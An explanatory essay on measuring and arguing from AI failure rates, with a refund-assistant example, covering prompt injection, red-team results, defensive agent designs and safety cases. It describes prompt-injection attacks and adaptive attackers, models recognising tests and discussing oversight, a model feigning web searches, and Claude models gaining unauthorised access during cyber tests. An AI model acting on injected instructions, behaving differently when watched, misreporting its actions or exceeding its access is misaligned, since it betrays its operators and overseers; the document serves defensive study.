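These methods mostly estimate how often one prompt fails, but the shop receives 100,000 different messages a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small sample. They estimate each query's probability $p$ of producing the harmful output and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

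In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer by a constant. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1}$ for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries can therefore be used to predict that a larger set will include a query that produces a harmful answer one time in ten, even if no query in the test produced one.

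Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 misuse queries to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce a harmful output, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because repeated sampling would have taken too much computation. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the sample and assumed that future queries would come from the same source.

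*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then examined real conversations after release.

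Over three releases, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall. But the simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

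Sample size limits this method too. If a catastrophe happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one.

### What makes a measured rate wrong

All these numbers depend on what counts as a test. Suppose the shop picks 3,000 messages and runs each one 1,000 times without a failure. Some messages may fail every time, so these three million runs show only that such messages make up less than one in 1,000. There could still be 100 wrong refunds a day.

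Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training of the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million with the original wording to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. The researchers could predict the highest risk among new rewordings quite well, but only after estimating the risk of many others.

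Grading mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. At a true rate of one in a million, three million tests contain about three failures. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers adds 3,000 false alarms, which staff must check by hand. If it also misses a fifth of the real failures at random, $n$ tests with no detected failures show a rate below $3.75/n$ instead of $3/n$. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind. Williams and colleagues note that graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to spot deception, and that future models may reason less openly.

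A month without failures is evidence only about the version that ran that month. If the shop edits its instructions every week, or the provider updates the model, no version lasts long enough to pass three million tests on live traffic. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may make the software. Conservative Bayesian inference can carry some confidence over to a new version, but only if the shop has separate evidence that the change did no harm.

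In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and much less from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For coding agents, whose results depend on files and network services, the researchers had a model imitate the tools' replies. Once the imitating model could consult the original conversation, the code and past tool results, another model could no longer tell the simulated runs from real ones.

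A realistic environment also matters because models can often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations came from tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of records from real traffic. This shows only that it can distinguish them when asked. In evaluations of scheming and cheating, however, its reasoning discussed the oversight process in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use, and a monitoring model judged more often than in real use that this had affected its decisions. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing three million recognisable tests is no evidence of how it will behave in use. In the simulated conversations, the researchers' three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic.

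The shop can avoid this problem by having staff check a random sample of refunds after the assistant has decided them, so that it can't tell which ones will be checked. If staff check 300 a day and find no mistake in a month, the failure rate that month was probably below one in 3,000, but there could still have been up to about 33 wrong refunds a day.

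## Failure rates when an attacker chooses the input

When staff check a random sample of refunds, they learn how often the assistant fails on the messages customers normally send. A fraudster, however, chooses messages to win an undeserved refund. Suppose only one in a billion of the $10^{470}$ possible 100-token messages would work. Honest customers may never write one, so the measured failure rate may be zero, but $10^{461}$ such messages still exist. The fraudster needs only one, and tests on ordinary messages don't show how hard one is to find.

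### Instructions and data in the same text

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a language model will read, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker can be the user, or whoever wrote an email, web page or document that the model processes for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, still lists prompt injection as the top risk for language models. The small number of incidents is weak evidence of safety, because it also depends on how many people have tried.

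Many websites used to have a similar flaw. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a program that pastes a visitor's text into an SQL query may let the visitor send commands to the database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text as data.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C says language models have no equivalent. The operator's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the data or training the model to prioritize instructions, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't distinguish between the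 two. He concludes that nobody may ever fully remove the risk. OpenAI conceded the same point that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its own on their behalf. They can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps to avoid language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is based on how current models work, and doesn't prove that nobody could build a model that separates instructions from data.

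Willison (2025) draws a stricter conclusion in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, a response to an article in *The Economist* that recommended the methods of Victorian engineers, who allowed for unreliable iron by building in extra strength. He mostly accepts this approach for software built on language models, but not for its security, where "99% is a failing grade". If 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will look for one and find it, whereas nobody chooses where poor iron weakens a bridge.

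Willison disputes the common objection that no security measure is perfect. He says parameterised queries protect his systems completely when he applies them correctly, and if someone reports a mistake in applying them, he can fix it and restore full protection. If such measures were only 99% effective, he adds, nothing people do online with relational databases would be safe.

This objection doesn't depend on randomness. The databases compromised by SQL injection were deterministic. Greedy decoding removes random sampling from a language model, but the model still reads instructions and data as one sequence. If a model did separate the two, it could sample its replies without being open to prompt injection.

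### Success over repeated attempts

As with repeated samples, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. An attacker facing a defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100.

Attackers' measured success rate often rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the security firm Gray Swan's figures for an older model. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

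The formula overestimates here because some targets are much weaker than others. In July 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

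The formula can also underestimate the danger, because attackers learn from their failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure teaches the attacker enough to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is then 90%, compared with 18% for independent attempts at a constant 1%. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the same text, and later attempts may nearly all succeed.

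### Results from 2026

The best models now do well against a fixed collection of attacks. Gray Swan built one such collection from public competitions, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker using these attacks had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The most resistant model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time. For most other models, the figure was between 24% and 53%.

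These rates depend on the set of attacks as much as on the model. In July, Anthropic had reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 with 15 attempts, on a smaller version of the test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The later test added scenarios and attacks, and it also let a safety filter pass some requests to an older model, so the two figures differ for more than one reason.

An adaptive attacker is a harder test. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then attacks the newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results from September for models that reason before answering. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The probes in the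 last column are a separate safeguard that checks tool output before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much less safe against the stronger one. The model was the same in both columns, so its users could learn little from the earlier attacker's 2.68% success rate about what a better attacker could do.

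The probes stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but with 200 attempts the attacker still broke every scenario. The success rate per attempt is therefore the relevant measure for an operator who expects a single attempt, but one who expects hundreds needs to know the share of scenarios broken.

Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive. The attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but the lower figures aren't forecasts either, because nobody knows how skilled the shop's next fraudster will be.

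The most encouraging result comes from agents that use a web browser. With all of Anthropic's safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Attempts in the same scenario are not independent, so the rule of three applies to the 110 scenarios and puts the failure rate below about 3%. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent would wrongly lower that bound to about 0.3%. The attacks also came from tests on an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would hold up against attacks developed for it.

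### Restricting what the agent can do

Willison and the NCSC both recommend assuming that the attack on the model will succeed and using ordinary code to limit the consequences. An agent can leak data to an attacker if it has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Willison argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of them, usually the way to send data out. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could do nothing for a customer that the customer couldn't do alone on the website.

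Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent accordingly, each of which leaves the attacker something:

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
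|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get a listed action chosen wrongly |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads outside data | Change the contents of a step, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only, say, yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
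| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Corrupt a value that ordinary software then passes to a tool |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query |

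The shop could combine several of these. One model reads the customer's message and may return only an order number and a reason from a short list. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the customer, looks up the price and calculates the largest refund. No wording can then make the system reveal another customer's order or pay more than the price. A customer can still falsely claim that a lamp arrived broken, but the same lie might work on a human clerk. Leaving a tool out of the grammar for tool calls, as described earlier, helps in the same way, as long as the software has no connection to that tool.

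CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. The model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system treats the model as a black box, labels data by origin and enforces its policies just before a tool call runs. The shop could, for example, forbid the assistant to send order details to any address that came from a message. The check would be based on where the address came from, so it wouldn't matter how persuasive the message was.

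Someone has to write those policies, and they protect only what they mention. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even restricted Python has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow. It proposes using a special language with bounded loops and simple conditions instead.

With this kind of security, agents complete fewer tasks. In the CaMeL team's own tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the protected system solved 77% and an unprotected one solved 84%. The drop can be larger when an agent must decide what to do next from what it has just read. If an email says "please follow the steps in the attached document", a secure agent can't simply follow them, even when the sender is honest.

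Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that loss. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give meaningful and reliable guarantees while they rely on the current class of language models, and they propose building narrower agents instead. They largely agree with the sceptics about general-purpose agents, but disagree about whether the shop needs one to handle refunds.

### Raising the attacker's cost

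Many companies will use more general agents anyway, and their remaining defences make attacks slower, more expensive or easier to notice. David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack and their failed tool calls can reveal them. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword, and against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

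Suppose that a fraudster's attempts each have a 1% chance of winning an undeserved $200, and that the shop detects 20% of failed attempts and closes the account. The chance of success before the account closes is

$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.8} \approx 4.8\%,$$

instead of 63% over 100 undisturbed attempts. An account is then worth about $9.60 to the fraudster on average. If opening one that passes the shop's checks costs more than that, the fraud doesn't pay. But this calculation holds only until the fraudster finds a message that works, so the shop also needs to notice a sudden run of similar claims.

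Here a defence that stops 99% of attempts can be good enough, because each successful attack costs the shop a limited and known amount. Willison's standard fits the theft of a customer database much better, because one successful attack is enough to steal the data and nobody can take it back.

Operators can also stack several defences. In Anthropic's strongest configuration, the probes inspect incoming data and a second filter blocks dangerous outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate the combined rate is as risky as it was with voting programs. In the table, the probes stopped 80% of the attempts that would have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. If the probes had worked equally well for both, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 would have fallen to about 4% instead of 15.76%. The attacks that could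 fool Sonnet 5 were probably also good at getting past the probes.

One safeguard can weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a filter against cybersecurity misuse that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that all the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though the filter may have left it with attacks that were easier to resist.

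Asking a person to confirm sensitive actions is another defense. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, so confirmation works best when requests are rare.

### When the barrier itself fails

Ordinary code can fail too. The shop's $200 check limits only the payments that pass through it. If a programmer adds gift cards as a second form of refund and forgets to connect the check, an attacker can get $900 in gift cards even though the check itself still works.

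Companies with far more expertise than the shop also make such mistakes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI security test had communicated with one another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

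Willison's 100% therefore describes the method when it is applied correctly, not the systems people build with it. David C recalls that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites still had no protection. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of break-ins.

A fair comparison would count the barriers that programmers set up wrongly as well as the attacks that get past a model. Willison is still right that the two kinds of failure differ in what happens when someone tries to fix them. The programmer who forgot the gift cards can connect them to the check and confirm that every route to a refund now passes through it. A developer who trains a model to resist one successful message has no comparable way to find out how many other messages still work.

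## How a safety case argues from failure rates

After testing its refund assistant, having people attack it and putting a $200 limit in its payment system, a shop must still decide whether the whole service is safe enough to run. Safety engineers justify such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and AI developers began to adopt it around 2024.

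A small case for the shop might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The service will almost never pay a refund above $200 |
| Argument | Every payment passes through the limit, and the limit rejects larger amounts |
| Evidence | A review of the code, a list of all payment routes, a million test payments |
| Assumption | Only authorised staff can change the limit |
| Doubt | A new kind of refund, such as gift cards, may bypass the limit |

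A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for giving evidence for the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" without explaining why that evidence is enough.

Engineers call a specific doubt a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as a record of a $900 refund would. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the test payments went through an old version of the software. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from evidence to claim, for instance because the tests covered only card payments, even if they were sound.

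### From component rates to a rate of harm

Nuclear plants and aircraft contain pumps, valves and relays that wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often each kind fails. They use a fault tree to calculate a rate of harm from those rates, working backwards from the harm through the events that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several events must all happen, and add them when any one event is enough. Adding is accurate when the events are all rare.

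For the shop, the harm is a refund above $200, and four things must go wrong. With invented rates and 100,000 requests a day, the calculation is:

| Event | Probability, if the earlier events have happened | Cases left per day |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for more than $200 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| The assistant grants the request | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| The checker misses the mistake | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
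| The payment limit fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 |

The shop should expect one such refund in 20,000 days, or about 55 years. The figure in the last row is a sum, because the limit can fail through a programming mistake, a payment route that bypasses it or a wrong setting.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its safeguards for robots in a similar way, as slices of Swiss cheese that each have holes but together prevent accidents. The layers don't all have to meet the same standard. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car with a simple emergency brake, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, and a learned safety system that acts before it. If the main system mistakes an obstacle for a cardboard box, the safety system can change lanes before the emergency brake is needed. The safety case only has to show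 that the learned safety system reduces how often the car needs the brake. Similarly, the shop's checker reduces how often the payment limit is needed.

Such calculations most often mislead in the middle column of the table. Suppose the checker and the payment limit both read the $200 figure from the same settings file, and someone types 2,000 by mistake. Both barriers then let through any refund up to $2,000. If the file is wrong for an average of 26 minutes a year, this accounts for half of the payment limit's failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The checker's overall miss rate and the shop's other measurements of individual barriers barely change, but the expected time between excessive refunds drops from 55 years to about five.

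Engineers call this a common cause. Improving the checker hardly helps, since even one that caught everything else would only extend the five years to five and a half. Giving each barrier its own copy of the limit helps far more, as long as staff don't update both copies with the same wrong number.

### Random faults and design faults

A relay that burns out has a random fault. A second relay helps because it will probably burn out at a different time. A typing mistake in a settings file, or a payment route that a programmer forgot, is a design fault (a "systematic" fault in the standards). Every copy of the system contains the fault from the start and fails when the right circumstances arise. Software doesn't wear out, so apart from faults in the machine it runs on, all of its faults are design faults.

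The shop's figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore an average over circumstances, most of which never trigger the fault. The limit doesn't fail at random, so a fraudster who discovers the gift-card route can trigger the fault every time.

Under the standard IEC 61508, engineers calculate a probability of dangerous failure for random hardware faults. They handle design faults separately, by rating each component on how carefully its makers developed it, including their quality control, management and verification. They can't claim a higher level for a safety function than its lowest-rated component allows, however good the hardware figures are.

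The standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, likewise requires more rigorous work where a failure would do more harm. Barrett and colleagues call this an indirect assessment of probability, because the developer shows that it followed the standard rather than measuring the failure rate. They point out that no such standard exists for the most advanced AI models, so developers have to decide for themselves how much work is enough.

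The voting experiments showed that language models make both slips, which rarely recur when the model is sampled again, and misunderstandings, which every copy of the model shares.

### Does software have a failure probability?

Some engineers object to assigning software a failure rate. They argue that a program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, so a probability only describes the engineer's ignorance. Aviation practice tends toward this view. Meeting the strictest level of DO-178C doesn't entitle a manufacturer to enter a failure probability for the software in a fault tree, because nobody could verify a probability as small as the analysis requires.

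Littlewood and Strigini defend the idea that software can have a failure rate. Even if the program doesn't change, its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. The rate depends on both the program and how it is used. A car that always brakes for a certain shadow has a real failure rate on a given road, and a different one on another road.

They have the stronger argument about meaning, but the sceptics are right about measurement at one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini themselves showed that testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. The dispute hardly matters to a business that can tolerate one error in 10,000 requests, because it can measure that rate. The development standards, though, prescribe the work without showing what failure rate it achieves.

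That weakness is worse for machine learning, where much of the prescribed work has no equivalent. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two views. On the dependability view, developers must understand almost completely how a system works and what could go wrong, which they can't do for a network trained on examples. On the trustworthiness view, testing, analysis and restrictions can sometimes justify relying on the network itself. They see merit in both views but lean towards the first, so they emphasize simple guards outside the network.

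### From red-team hours to expected harm

A developer of a general-purpose assistant has a harder task than the shop, because the harm happens elsewhere and may never have happened before. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. If the model can do it, the developer has a red team (people paid to break the safeguards) measure how hard it is to make the model do it. According to the paper, turning that measurement into an estimate of overall risk needs more research.

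*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to argue from failure rates, using an imaginary developer. The safety case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who might spend weeks or months trying to cause a large-scale disaster. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-team members try to get useful answers to them. For each member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. Banning accounts would interrupt this work, so the developer adds time to a member's total in place of a ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban.

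An "uplift model" then converts time into risk. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that someone who invests time $t$ succeeds, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time people are willing to invest, $a$ the number of attempts per year and $D$ the damage per success. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this without the assistant and again with it. The safeguards enter through

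$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $r$ is a number of requests, $Q$ the number that a person makes per day and $E(r)$ the time needed to evade the safeguards for all of them. The safeguards don't stop anyone outright in this model. They make the same progress take longer, and some people give up first.

Suppose that ten people a year make an attempt, eight of whom will invest 30 days and two 120 days. Suppose also that every day of useful work with the assistant costs three more days of evading its safeguards. Someone with 120 days then gets only as far as an unhindered person would in 30. With invented chances of success, the model gives:

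| | Success in 30 days | Success in 120 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.028 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.360 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 0.048 |

The assistant adds about one disaster every three years without safeguards, and one every 50 years with them. The developer releases the model only if the added damage is below a threshold fixed in advance.

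The estimate can quickly become outdated if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for any question. The last row then gradually turns into the one above it. The red team therefore keeps working after release, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to use it. Clymer and colleagues say their approach probably fails for harms that take only a few days.

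They also call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The number of attempts, the chances of success and much of the case's underlying evidence come from expert judgement. The conclusion depends just as much on the red team's skill. A jump like the one Gray Swan's stronger attacker achieved against Claude Opus 5 would shrink $E(r)$ and overturn the result. Still, the model shows a developer which numbers the conclusion depends on, which a bare statement that the red team found the safeguards "robust" wouldn't show.

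### How confident can anyone be in the claims?

The uplift model estimates a rate of harm, but it doesn't show how likely the argument behind that estimate is to be right. Barrett and colleagues compare this likelihood to the track record of a forecaster who predicts sun and whose past forecasts were right 95% of the time. They examined it using Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which first requires a valid argument, in which each claim follows from those beneath it. Critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. The developer must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or openly accept what is left as a residual risk. Probabilities are assigned only after these steps.

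They applied it to part of a case about cyberattacks. The main claim was that, after a new type of AI-enabled attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and the company shuts down the model within one more. A fourth claim is that no delays occur between these steps. Three more are that the evidence for each step is relevant, which makes seven components in all.

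If the components are independent, the probability that the top claim holds is their product. A more cautious method adds up the doubts:

$$P(\text{claim}) \ge 1 - (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n),$$

where $d_i$ is the probability that component $i$ is false. This bound holds whether or not the components are independent. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three steps, and some doubt about the others, the product was about 20% and the cautious bound was zero. To reach 95%, each of the seven components needs a probability of about 99.3% by either method.

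A full case may have a hundred components. If confidence in each is 99.3%, multiplying them gives about 50% for the whole case, the same exponential decay that LeCun described for tokens. Spelling out a hidden assumption also lowers the total, because it adds a component, even though the case already depended on that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such figures mainly to compare arguments or find weak spots. Practitioners are warier still. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 practitioners had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view.

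A safety case also needs a way to estimate its probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their 50 "experts" were all instances of GPT-4o-mini playing different roles. The panel estimated a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage a developer from shutting down its model, and repeated runs differed by only a few points. This consistency doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because 50 copies of one model can easily share a mistake. The panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, but nobody can score most doubts about a safety case this way.

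The most useful result may be doubt about whether the company would take the model offline when doing so would cost it revenue. A successful drill shows that staff can do it within a day, but the company loses no revenue in a drill.

### When the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg discussed what this kind of doubt does to very small probabilities. Their main example was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. A reader of such an argument should calculate

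$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a disaster at $10^{-9}$, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the probability would be $10^{-3}$. The overall probability is then about $10^{-5}$, or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the argument's estimate from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-12}$ would barely change the total.

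Competent people make such mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute.

A small probability estimate can still be informative under this formula, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion and many imaginable disasters are very unlikely whatever anyone argues. The reader has to estimate $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})$ from other knowledge, which may be the hardest part.

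The shop can estimate how much an omission from its fault tree would matter. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tree has left out a payment route through which all the excessive refunds would pass. The limit would then be useless, and excessive refunds would occur once every two days, or 183 times a year, as in the table's third row. Allowing for that 1% chance raises the expected number from 0.018 a year to about 1.8. If excessive refunds did occur every two days, the shop would soon notice and correct its tree, but a developer whose argument concerns a catastrophe can't wait for one to reveal an omission.

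A second argument helps if it has different weaknesses. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, both will be flawed in 1 in 10,000 cases. When the same team writes both arguments, independence is as doubtful as it was for the missile programs.

### What developers published in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, examines whether Anthropic's models might act against their users' or developers' interests in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman writes that the report took six months of work, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine pathways to harm. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".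 An internal team and METR each reviewed the report.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated four risks from the company's models as a whole. The risks of sabotage by AI models and of help with known types of chemical or biological weapons were "very low but not negligible". The risk from automated research was "very low", and the risk of help with novel weapons was low "with substantial uncertainty". In April, the company rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by its Mythos Preview model as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August, the rating for misalignment had risen to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

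The August report has something like a fault tree. It divides the harm from misalignment into several kinds and factors each into a product of three terms. But it gives most of the terms as words such as "low" and "somewhat low", which can't be multiplied. Several of its claims also treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence of safety, which works only if models can't hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. If they can, those claims all weaken at once, much as two barriers that share a settings file can fail together.

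The same report disclosed that a barrier had failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the chats took place over eleven months. The users were contractors, so the danger was probably smaller than it would have been with the public. But the example case by Clymer and colleagues includes a claim that safeguards will stay in place, supported by the developer's procedures and the observation that no outsider seems both willing and able to remove them. That observation does not rule out failures like Anthropic's, in which the filters were off without an outsider removing them.

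External critics could look for such gaps. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of these reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and he questions the omission of cyberattacks from the main dangers.

Google DeepMind estimates expected harm, at least to rank the scenarios in which its models might help someone build a weapon. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. Using them to set priorities is reasonable, since a ranking can be correct even when the errors are too large for the absolute figures to be useful.

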